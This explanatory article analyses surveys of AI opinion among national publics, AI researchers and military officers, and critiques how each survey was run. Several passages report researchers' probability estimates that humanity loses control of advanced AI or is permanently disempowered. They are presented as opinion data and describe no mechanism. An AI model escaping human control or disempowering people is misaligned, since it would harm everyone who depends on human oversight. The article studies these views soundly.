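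Another problem is that Gallup only asks people about their attitudes to AI if they have heard of it. In the median country, 81% have, according to Gault. If 55% of that group expect AI to improve their lives, they make up only 45% of all adults. A majority of all adults would require 62% of those who have heard of AI. People who haven't heard of it are likely to be poorer, older and more rural than average, and nobody knows what they would think of it if they had. Almost everyone in the United States has heard of AI, so a comparison with a low-awareness country compares nearly all Americans with only the better-informed part of the other country's population.

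Ipsos interviews people online, and in poorer countries its samples over-represent city dwellers with good internet access. Its averages also don't represent the opinion of the world's population, because they give small countries the same weight as large ones.

Answering styles also differ between cultures. Agreement bias is stronger in some countries than in others, and people in some places tend to avoid extreme answers. Suppose 50% of people in a country are actually excited about AI and 40% are nervous, but a habit of agreeing adds 10 points to each. Comparing countries on excitement alone would rank this one too high. The difference between the two answers would still be 10 points, so it is a safer basis for comparison, but it doesn't correct for a preference for middle answers. In Pew's question, that preference would lower both "more concerned" and "more excited", and could make a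 country look calmer than it is.

### Explaining the "worried West"

Gallup's researchers call one of their results the paradox of the worried West. Gault reports that negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones in only three of the places surveyed: the United States, Egypt and Palestine. The Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta ranked near the top for worry, but positive feelings still led there, so people in those countries are better described as ambivalent than hostile.

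Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that worrying about AI seems to be uniquely Western. The results from Egypt and Palestine make that conclusion premature. The first 37 countries also did not include India, Australia or Malaysia, and Diego-Rosell had not yet seen results for Germany or France.

Other pollsters have found a similar pattern using different questions, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one survey. Ipsos reports that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to be excited about AI and to see more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. In a poll published by GZERO Media (2026), people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, and the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse.

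Ipsos' urban samples may exaggerate optimism in poorer countries, but they can't be the main explanation for the contrast with richer ones. Pew and Gallup don't rely on online interviews in poorer countries, and Pew also finds concern especially widespread in high-income countries. Gallup may exaggerate the contrast in its own figures by leaving out people who haven't heard of AI.

A habit of agreeing with survey statements doesn't explain the regional differences either. If people in Asia and Latin America simply agreed with more statements, they would agree more often that AI makes them nervous as well as excited, but Ipsos finds that Europeans and North Americans are more nervous. The habit could still inflate the differences in excitement, and a preference for middle answers could affect some of Pew's results.

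People in richer countries tend to be more worried about AI, but there are large exceptions, so wealth can't be the only cause. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, around half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece, but also in Brazil, which is much poorer. The lowest figure was 16%, in South Korea, a rich country. Singapore is also rich and is among the more optimistic countries in Gallup's survey. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* likewise finds more pessimism in richer countries but little that the optimistic ones have in common.

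Expectations about economic growth might account for some of the exceptions. People whose living standards have risen quickly have seen new technology arrive alongside better jobs, and may expect the same of AI. Ipsos found that Americans were the most likely of the nationalities it surveyed to think that AI would worsen their country's economy, which fits this explanation, but that answer is itself an opinion about AI and so can't independently explain American pessimism. South Korea doesn't fit the explanation well either, since its economy has grown slowly in recent years. To test the idea, researchers would need to ask the same people about their country's general economic prospects and then about AI.

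Surveys differ on how views about AI and jobs vary with national income. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries are more likely than those in middle-income ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* describes a survey in which net concern about job losses was higher in low-income economies (+7) than in high-income ones (−20). It ranged from +61 in the Philippines to −45 in Estonia.

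The two surveys may differ because one measures what people expect for their country and the other measures how threatened they feel personally. Ipsos found this split among Americans, who were more pessimistic than people in most countries about AI's effect on the job market but less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally. Someone in a country with little unemployment insurance has more to fear from losing a job, even if she thinks it less likely. So people in the "worried West" are worried about what AI will do to society, but may be less worried than people in other regions about their own livelihoods. Southeast Asians can be among the most optimistic about AI while also being among the most afraid for their jobs.

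Ipsos attributes American pessimism to distrust. Many Americans believe that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful", and they expect AI to serve the same people. The party figures partly support this explanation, since confidence in regulation and concern about AI moved together in both parties. Distrust is a less convincing explanation for the West as a whole, because the Netherlands and New Zealand rank near the top for worry about AI, yet people there tend to trust their governments more than Americans do. Ipsos also finds similar pessimism in Canada, Australia and Great Britain. This suggests that English-language news and social media might play a part, but people in Italy and Greece are just as concerned.

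Diego-Rosell suggests another possible explanation for the three places where negative feelings led. Where people already feel a lot of stress and worry, some of it may affect how they react to AI. This is plausible for Palestine, where people were surveyed during a war, and perhaps for the United States. Gallup can't tell how much of the response is specific to AI, but it could check by also asking people in each country how they feel about another new technology. If Americans were equally gloomy about that, the explanation would lie in the national mood rather than in their beliefs about AI.

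## AI researchers: who counts as an expert, and what they answer

When asked the same survey questions, AI researchers are more positive about AI than the public. But there is no register of AI researchers, so each survey team makes its own list of people to invite, and its results describe only the kind of person on that list.

### How surveys find their experts

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,013 experts for the Pew Research Center, selecting people who lived in the United States and had been authors or presenters at one or more of 21 AI conferences. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), wrote to people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, an online repository, since January 2020. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, invited people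 who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Their survey, known as the AI Impacts survey, led to the headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

| Survey | People invited | Answers analysed | Response rate | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | Authors and presenters at 21 conferences, US only | 1,013 | 12% | August–October 2024 |
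| O’Donovan and colleagues (UCL) | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, worldwide | 4,260 | 7.6% | June–July 2024 |
| Grace and colleagues (AI Impacts) | Authors at six leading venues, worldwide | 2,778 | 15% | October 2023 |

Pew's list covers the widest range of work, including trade events such as the AI Summit New York and meetings on law, ethics and government, but it excludes anyone who lives outside the United States. UCL's list has no residency limit, but it excludes anyone who first posted a paper after February 2024, and the questionnaire was only in English. AI Impacts left out people who publish only at conferences on AI ethics. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that two of these conferences, FAccT and AIES, were missing. Both are on Pew's list.

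All three lists miss people who build AI systems but neither publish nor speak at conferences, such as engineers whose employers keep their work secret. Most respondents were men, and most worked at universities. In Pew's survey, 74% were men, 66% worked at a college or university and 40% were students. In UCL's, 81% were men and 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

The invitations differed too. AI Impacts paid $50 and described its survey vaguely to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views on AI's dangers. Pew paid $25 and rewrote its invitation to stress the topic after a poor early response. UCL paid nothing. Pew could not weight the answers because nobody knows the true make-up of the profession, and McClain and colleagues say their results represent only the experts who responded.

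### The overall verdict

Pew asked experts and the public what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 56% expected a positive effect and 15% a negative one, compared with 17% and 35% of the public. Another 23% of experts and 33% of the public expected equally positive and negative effects, and 6% of experts and 16% of the public were unsure.

UCL's survey asked AI researchers whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and let them answer that the two are equal. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87% said the benefits outweigh or equal the risks and 9% said the risks outweigh the benefits. They give the corresponding figures for the British public as 57% and 28%, from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey.

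UCL has also publicised a more striking pair of figures, 54% of researchers against 13% of the public. These are the people who said that the benefits outweigh the risks, without those who said the two are equal. The two versions are consistent. Subtracting 54% from 87% leaves 33% of researchers who saw a balance, and subtracting 13% from 57% leaves 44% of the public. (The Office for National Statistics put the public's figures at 14% and 43%, a difference small enough to be rounding.)

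One set of answers therefore gives three different gaps between researchers and the public:

- 41 points, for those who see more benefits than risks
- 30 points, for those who see at least as many benefits as risks
- 19 points, for those who see more risks than benefits

These are all correct, but the 87% is easy to misread because it includes the third of researchers who would not choose a side.

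Pew's results are similar, with a gap between experts and the public of 39 points in positive answers and 20 in negative ones. Among people who took a side, 33% of the public were positive in both countries, compared with 79% of Pew's experts and 86% of UCL's researchers. The two teams got nearly the same results using different lists and questions, so the gap probably isn't due to how either team found its experts.

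Both surveys depended on volunteers, so they could still share a bias. Pew's experts gave 3.7 positive answers for every negative one, while the public gave 0.49. If the two groups held the same views, experts with positive views would have to be nearly eight times as likely as those with negative views to answer Pew's email. That is hard to believe, especially because people who worry about AI also have a reason to answer a survey about it.

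### Agreement about harms

Experts and the public disagree mostly about benefits. The table shows results from McClain and colleagues. The gap is the experts' percentage minus the public's.

| | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expect a positive effect over 20 years on** | | | |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | +50 |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | +48 |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | +40 |
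| School education | 61% | 24% | +37 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | +28 |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% | +8 |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | +2 |
| **Extremely or very concerned about** | | | |
| People getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | +4 |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% | −20 |
| Job losses | 25% | 56% | −31 |

Experts were as worried as the public about information and bias, and more of them expected AI to harm elections (61%, compared with 50% of the public). But the public was more than twice as likely as experts to be highly concerned about job losses, and 64% of the public expected fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts.

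O'Donovan and colleagues gave AI researchers the same list of possible harms that the British public had seen, and both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social contact among researchers. The groups differed more on benefits. About 36% of the British public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. This fits Bao's earlier finding that American scientists expected more benefits than the public did but about as much harm.

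The experts were more optimistic about AI than about the people in charge of it. In Pew's survey, 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

### Good outcomes, bad outcomes and extinction

AI Impacts asked researchers about a more distant and more powerful technology, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers had to assume that it would exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The survey gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad effect.

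Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48.4% of these net optimists, or about a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Likewise, 58.6% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Their mean estimate was 9%, down from 14% in the 2022 survey, while the American public became more concerned about AI over the same period.

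Three random groups of respondents each answered a different additional question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

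The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Researchers also rated extinction from losing control of AI (the last row) as more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, which is inconsistent because the first is only one form of the second. The difference was larger than chance would usually produce, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

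Researchers also worried about risks other than extinction. Some 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of worsening economic inequality. They were divided on the pace of AI: 35% would be most optimistic if progress were slower than it is now, and 38% if it were faster. They agreed more about safety research, which 70% wanted society to give higher priority.

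### The dispute over AI Impacts' questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction. Critics also noted that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the main threats to humanity.

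O'Donovan and colleagues object more generally that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and conceals how varied and uncertain their views are.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think there is a risk to human existence, and that at least one survey should ask them. She also pointed to her own writing on arguments against expecting extinction. Her team tried to reduce bias by giving random groups different question wordings and by inviting researchers from more venues than before. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the study, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

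The assumption Dietterich points to doesn't account for the results. It applies to the question about long-run effects but not to the three extinction questions, whose medians were as high or higher. The objection to treating the answers as forecasts is stronger. The researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of doing every *task* better than humans by 2047, but didn't give them the same chance of doing every *occupation* better until 2116. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that this gap looks like an effect of wording. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. The 5% figure is better evidence that many AI researchers take extinction seriously than that the probability of extinction is 5%.

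UCL's survey asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. But a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily be more worried about something she thinks is certain. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately. Together, the four categories give at most about 10% for fears about powerful AI, close to the share for malicious use.

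So the two surveys are compatible. Extinction isn't the main concern of most researchers, but many of them still give it a probability that would be alarming for any other technology.

### Newer panels

All three surveys predate current models, and researchers who answered in 2023 and 2024 were judging much weaker systems. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert just over three hours, with an 80% success rate.

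AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, posted in October 2025, Grace wrote that the results were coming soon.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer questions about AI every month, provides the closest thing to an update on the overall verdict. It defines experts more broadly than the three earlier surveys did. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at think tanks. The panel also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

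The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5% of the panel's experts, 69.8% of its superforecasters and 42.0% of its public participants expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts' figure is almost the same as Pew's 56% in 2024. Pew surveyed different people, so the comparison doesn't prove that expert opinion stayed the same, but it shows no sign that expert optimism collapsed as the models improved.

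The public's 42.0% in LEAP almost certainly doesn't reflect a rise from Pew's 17%, since Pew's 2026 survey found that only 16% of Americans expected a positive effect on society. People who agree to spend time forecasting AI are probably more interested in it than most, and the answer options may also have differed. LEAP's gap of about 16 points between experts and the public is therefore a poor guide to the national gap.

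LEAP also found the usual agreement between experts and the public about harms. Among its respondents, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. They differed more on problem-solving, which 72.7% of experts but only 48.6% of the public expected AI to improve.

Several other recent expert studies cover only dangers, so they don't show whether experts think the benefits are greater, and a headline based on any of them would make experts sound gloomier than they are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had 272 experts rank risks in a Delphi study, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* (2026), the top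 concerns included job disruption, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a wave of LEAP that covers only risks, and a wave on benefits is due to follow.

### Why experts are more positive

Demographics explain part of the 39-point gap between Pew's experts and the public. In the general population, men are more positive about AI than women, and Asian Americans are more positive than other groups. Pew's experts were 74% men and 50% Asian. If the public had the experts' mix of men and women, the share who are positive about AI would rise from 17% to about 20%. With the experts' racial mix, it would be about 24%. Even if the two effects add up, they account for only about 10 points of the gap.

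There are four common explanations for the rest.

#### Experts know more

Many researchers believe some version of the view that they judge AI more favourably and more accurately than other people because they understand it better and so can see that many fears are groundless. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) also found that researchers tend to blame public mistrust on a lack of knowledge.

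AI researchers know more than most people about how the systems work, but that doesn't make them experts on elections, labour markets or even AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled machine-learning experts had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

The claim that understanding removes fear is the weaker step, because experts are no calmer than the public about misinformation, bias and elections. They are also more pessimistic about some jobs. In Pew's survey, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and for lawyers the figures were 38% and 23%. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI's risks seemed to give higher probabilities of disaster, although this may be because worried people think about the subject more.

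Knowledge may do more to explain the experts' view of the benefits. When Pew asked whether today's AI would drive people around better than a human driver, 51% of experts and 19% of the public said it would. Experts may have seen evidence on this that most people haven't.

But experts with similar knowledge can disagree widely. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men and only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The 27-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. One possible reason is that men and women specialise in different subjects. Pew invited speakers from conferences on fairness and ethics as well as from trade fairs, but did not publish separate results for each. If more of the women came from the ethics conferences, subject would explain part of the gap. O'Donovan and colleagues found that women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry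 (8% against 4%).

Familiarity with AI is easier to test than knowledge. In 2024, 98% of Pew's experts had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of the public. But Americans' views of AI haven't improved as more of them have tried it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an opt-in survey in which the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. Over the same period, the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%, and confidence that it would act in the public interest stayed at about 46%.

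This is evidence against familiarity as the explanation, but weaker evidence against knowledge, because people evidently use AI without learning much about it. Rutgers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%, even though 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. To test the knowledge explanation fairly, researchers could teach a random group of people how AI works and compare their opinions with everyone else's.

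#### Experts picture different systems

If researchers think of the tools they build and the public thinks of fake videos or the *Terminator*, the two groups could give opposite answers about "AI" without disagreeing about any particular system.

There is good evidence that experts and the public picture different things when they think of AI. McClain and colleagues found that 79% of experts thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of Americans said they did. The experts were presumably counting AI that works unnoticed in the background. O'Donovan and colleagues also warn that AI researchers differ from one another, since some work on theory and others on particular applications.

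If this were the main cause, the gap should shrink when people are asked about a specific kind of AI. It was 40 points for medical care and 37 for school education, about the same as the 39 points for AI in general. Respondents could still have pictured different things, since each field has many uses of AI. The question about driving left much less room for that, and the gap was still 32 points. In Germany, Brauner and colleagues gave experts and the public identical descriptions of what AI might do, and the experts were still more positive.

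When AI Impacts told researchers to imagine machines that surpass humans at every task, two-thirds still thought good outcomes more likely than bad, so their optimism doesn't come only from having modest tools in mind. Researchers and the public probably disagree partly because they picture different kinds of AI, but that doesn't explain most of the gap between them.

#### Experts gain from AI

Researchers earn their living from AI, which also makes their skills valuable. People tend to think well of what benefits them, so researchers might judge AI too favorably even if they are honest.

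In Pew's survey, 76% of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. It is less clear how far this affects their judgement of AI's wider effects. 56% of experts expected a good result for the country, so at least 20% expected to benefit personally without expecting a good result for the country.

Comparing sectors gives a rough test of whether self-interest explains experts' optimism, because people at AI companies usually have more money at stake than academics. About 63% of experts at private companies expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% at universities. With only about 210 company experts in the sample, that difference is barely larger than chance could produce. The academics were still 38 points more positive than the public. But their careers depend on AI too, and many of the students probably hoped for jobs in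 the industry, so the comparison can't rule out self-interest.

Self-interest shows more clearly in experts' judgements of AI companies. Only 39% of experts in the private sector had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 60% at universities, while the two groups differed much less in their confidence in the government. In UCL's survey, researchers working in firms were also more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much. But they were slightly more likely to name hype or job losses as their main worry, which would be surprising if they were defending their employers.

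LEAP's superforecasters don't fit this explanation well, since they evidently didn't need a career in AI to be optimistic about it. They are on the panel for their forecasting record, and they were more positive than the experts.

#### Optimists enter the field

The last explanation is that people who think AI will do good are more likely to study it, and people who come to fear it are more likely to leave. A survey of those who remain would then find optimists even if working on AI had changed nobody's mind. When an interviewer on 80,000 Hours suggested that people who thought AI harmful might not go into the industry, Eileen Yam of Pew agreed that they might not still be there.

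Selection could produce the whole gap if people who are positive about AI were nearly eight times as likely to become AI experts as people who are negative. A factor that large was implausible for answering an email, but it is less implausible for choosing a career, because few people spend years training for work they expect to harm their country.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey answers. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the event, the median attendee put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40% to 60%, while researchers surveyed by AI Impacts had given a median of 5% on a similar question. The Harvard question assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the answers,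 and AI had advanced between the two surveys. Even so, people who choose to attend such an event are clearly not a representative sample. Kestin and Soares suggest that self-selection into the career may similarly lower AI researchers' estimates.

Pew found similar optimism across age groups. Among experts under 30, many of them still students, 57% expected a positive effect, as did 56% of those aged 30 to 44 and 54% of those aged 45 or over. If pessimists steadily left the field, or if years of working with AI made people more positive, older experts should be the most optimistic. The results fit selection at the start of a career better than either of those explanations. They aren't conclusive, because the older experts entered the field when AI was less famous and much less capable.

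Selection into AI also can't be the full explanation, since the superforecasters weren't selected that way. They and the AI experts may instead share something broader, such as an education or temperament that makes people comfortable with new technology.

If selection is the main cause, the experts' verdict would partly reflect opinions they held before entering the field, making it weaker evidence about AI than it appears. The experts could still be right, just as people who become doctors probably think well of medicine before they start, and with good reason. To measure the effect of selection, researchers would have to ask students for their views before they choose a subject, then ask the same people again ten years later, including those who went into other fields.

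## Members of the armed forces

The main surveys of soldiers' views on AI covered officers and trainee officers. They measured three judgements that are easy to confuse: whether AI is beneficial, whether a particular system will work as expected, and whether the armed forces should use it. Some measured the third by whether soldiers said they would serve beside the system. A respondent can answer one of these questions favourably and another unfavourably.

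### West Point cadets and young civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, with 702 civilians. The cadets answered in May 2025, while taking a compulsory course in international relations. Of those invited, 45% completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. The civilians had answered in 2022, in a larger survey of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. To make the groups more alike, the researchers kept only civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

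Both groups said how far they agreed with several statements about AI. The table gives net agreement, which is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

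Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported the figures in the first row as the percentages of cadets and civilians who saw beneficial applications. Unless nobody disagreed, the true percentages are higher, and could be up to 93.9% for cadets (from 87.7%) and 86.3% for civilians (from 72.5%). The cadets were more positive in any case, by between 1 and 21 points.

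Defense One also reported that about twice as many cadets as civilians worried about AI's dangers, but that doesn't follow from the net figures. For example, each group's net agreement would be about the same as in the table if 60% of cadets agreed that AI is dangerous and 24% disagreed, while 50% of civilians agreed and 34% disagreed.

None of these statements compares AI's risks with its benefits. The cadets agreed more than the civilians both that AI is beneficial and that it is dangerous, and at least 24% of the cadets must have agreed with both statements. They therefore look more ambivalent than the civilians rather than simply more favourable.

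Both groups gave these opinions after an exercise in which an AI adviser was wrong about half the time. The cadets were better at the exercise, so they were probably better at noticing the adviser's mistakes. That could be one reason they doubted that AI is more accurate than humans.

### Following an AI's advice

The exercise tested how people use AI advice, which may differ from what they say about it. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or as still being tested.

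Following a machine's wrong advice is a sign of over-reliance, or automation bias, and rejecting its correct advice is a sign of distrust, or algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues looked for both in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%, counting the trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, an estimated 8% of cadets and 18% of civilians followed it, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

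Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, while the civilians treated the two almost alike. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible in general, but in this experiment that adviser was no more likely to be right.

The results on distrust are harder to interpret. The researchers report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so people must have kept their first answer in about nine out of ten trials where it was right. Many had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

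Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their totals suggest that they also counted trials in which it did not. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine randomly assigned conditions involved AI advice. That would give about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 trials with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer, and the study counts 1,592. The nearly equal percentages are therefore weak evidence that cadets and civilians distrust AI equally.

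The result on over-reliance is better supported. Wrong advice can mislead only someone who was right to begin with, and cadets were right more often than civilians in the practice rounds (77% of the time versus 52%). Cadets therefore probably had more chances to be misled, but they still made fewer mistakes from following wrong advice.

It is less clear that military training was the reason. The civilians' 52% is barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer. The adjustment for skill should remove some of this effect, but five practice rounds measure skill and effort only roughly. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the effect of training. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of training in the average military.

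Kahn and colleagues also combined the answers to seven statements about AI into a trust score from 0 to 1. Cadets and civilians had almost the same average score (0.61 and 0.59), but cadets were less than half as likely to follow the AI's mistakes. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to how someone will use a particular system.

### What makes officers trust a system

Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, has studied trust with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate a series of imaginary profiles whose features vary at random. One profile might describe a very precise, fully autonomous system that carries out strikes, and the next a less precise one that collects intelligence under human control. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can estimate how much each one affects the ratings.

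Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated nine profiles on a scale from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The profiles varied in nine features:

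- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- precision
- the degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of American soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
- regulation (none, American or international)
- which other country had adopted the technology

The effect of full autonomy, for example, is the average rating of all the fully autonomous profiles (0.59) minus the average rating of all the profiles in which a human and the machine shared control (0.68), which gives −0.09. The two sets of profiles should be alike on average in every other respect, so apart from chance, the difference must come from autonomy. Statisticians call this difference the average marginal component effect.

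The table shows the main effects, and converts them back to the five-point scale that the officers used.

| Feature | Change | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | On the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 to the highest number | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Precision | From moderate to maximum | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Regulation | From none to international | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Autonomy | From shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 | −0.4 |
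| Purpose | From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| Mission | From medium to high contribution | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Officers also put more trust in systems that saved more American soldiers. Their trust did not clearly depend on the platform or on which other country had adopted the technology, even when that country was China or Russia. American regulation raised trust about as much as international regulation did.

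Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, but the size of that effect depends partly on the range of casualties Lushenko chose. One officer mentioned profiles with 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties, and going from almost none to thousands is a much bigger change than going from "moderate" to "maximum" precision. A smaller range would probably have produced a smaller effect, so the results don't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about precision.

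Lushenko emphasises that officers are sceptical of AI, and several wrote that they would never fully trust it or leave the final decision to it. Their average trust ratings showed less scepticism. Full autonomy reduced trust, but the average for fully autonomous systems was still above the midpoint of 0.5, though it fell to 0.47 at the highest number of civilian casualties. These averages don't show that officers would trust an autonomous weapon, because they cover many kinds of hypothetical systems, and full autonomy lowered trust further when the purpose was strikes.

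In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Lushenko reports that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, producing more than 800 ratings. Having several ratings from each officer makes it easier to detect what changes their trust, but it doesn't make the sample more representative of the armed forces. Lushenko describes it as a convenience sample, meaning the officers were chosen because they were easy to reach. Most were between 36 and 55, and their attendance at a war college makes them likely candidates for senior posts.

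It is also unclear whether the officers were judging AI for strategic decisions or for use on the battlefield. *AI, trust, and the war room* presents the results as trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as how to manage a crisis. But the scenario described a new technology used by army forces in a war, and some of its features, such as the platform, make more sense for battlefield equipment. The Modern War Institute article presents the same experiment as a study of trust in machines on the battlefield, which fits the questions better. Lushenko argues that officers probably weigh similar considerations in both cases, but the experiment didn't test this.

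### Approving a system without trusting it

Lushenko defines trust as an expectation that a technology will reliably do what it should. Approval is a judgement that the armed forces should adopt it. Someone can reasonably have one without the other. For example, an officer may not trust an automatic defence system that she expects to miss one incoming missile in five, but she has good reason to approve it if her crew would miss two in five without it.

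Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, measured trust and approval separately. Officers at the same two war colleges read one of several randomly assigned scenarios and rated both their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5. Four scenarios combined a level of decision, tactical or strategic, with human or machine oversight. A fifth, the baseline, specified neither. Lushenko uses these names for the four combinations:

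| Decisions | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical (on the battlefield) | Centaur warfare | Minotaur warfare |
| Strategic (about the war as a whole) | Mosaic warfare | Singleton warfare |

A centaur has a human head and a horse's body, so the name suggests a human directing machines. A minotaur has a bull's head on a human body, and in minotaur warfare the machine directs the humans.

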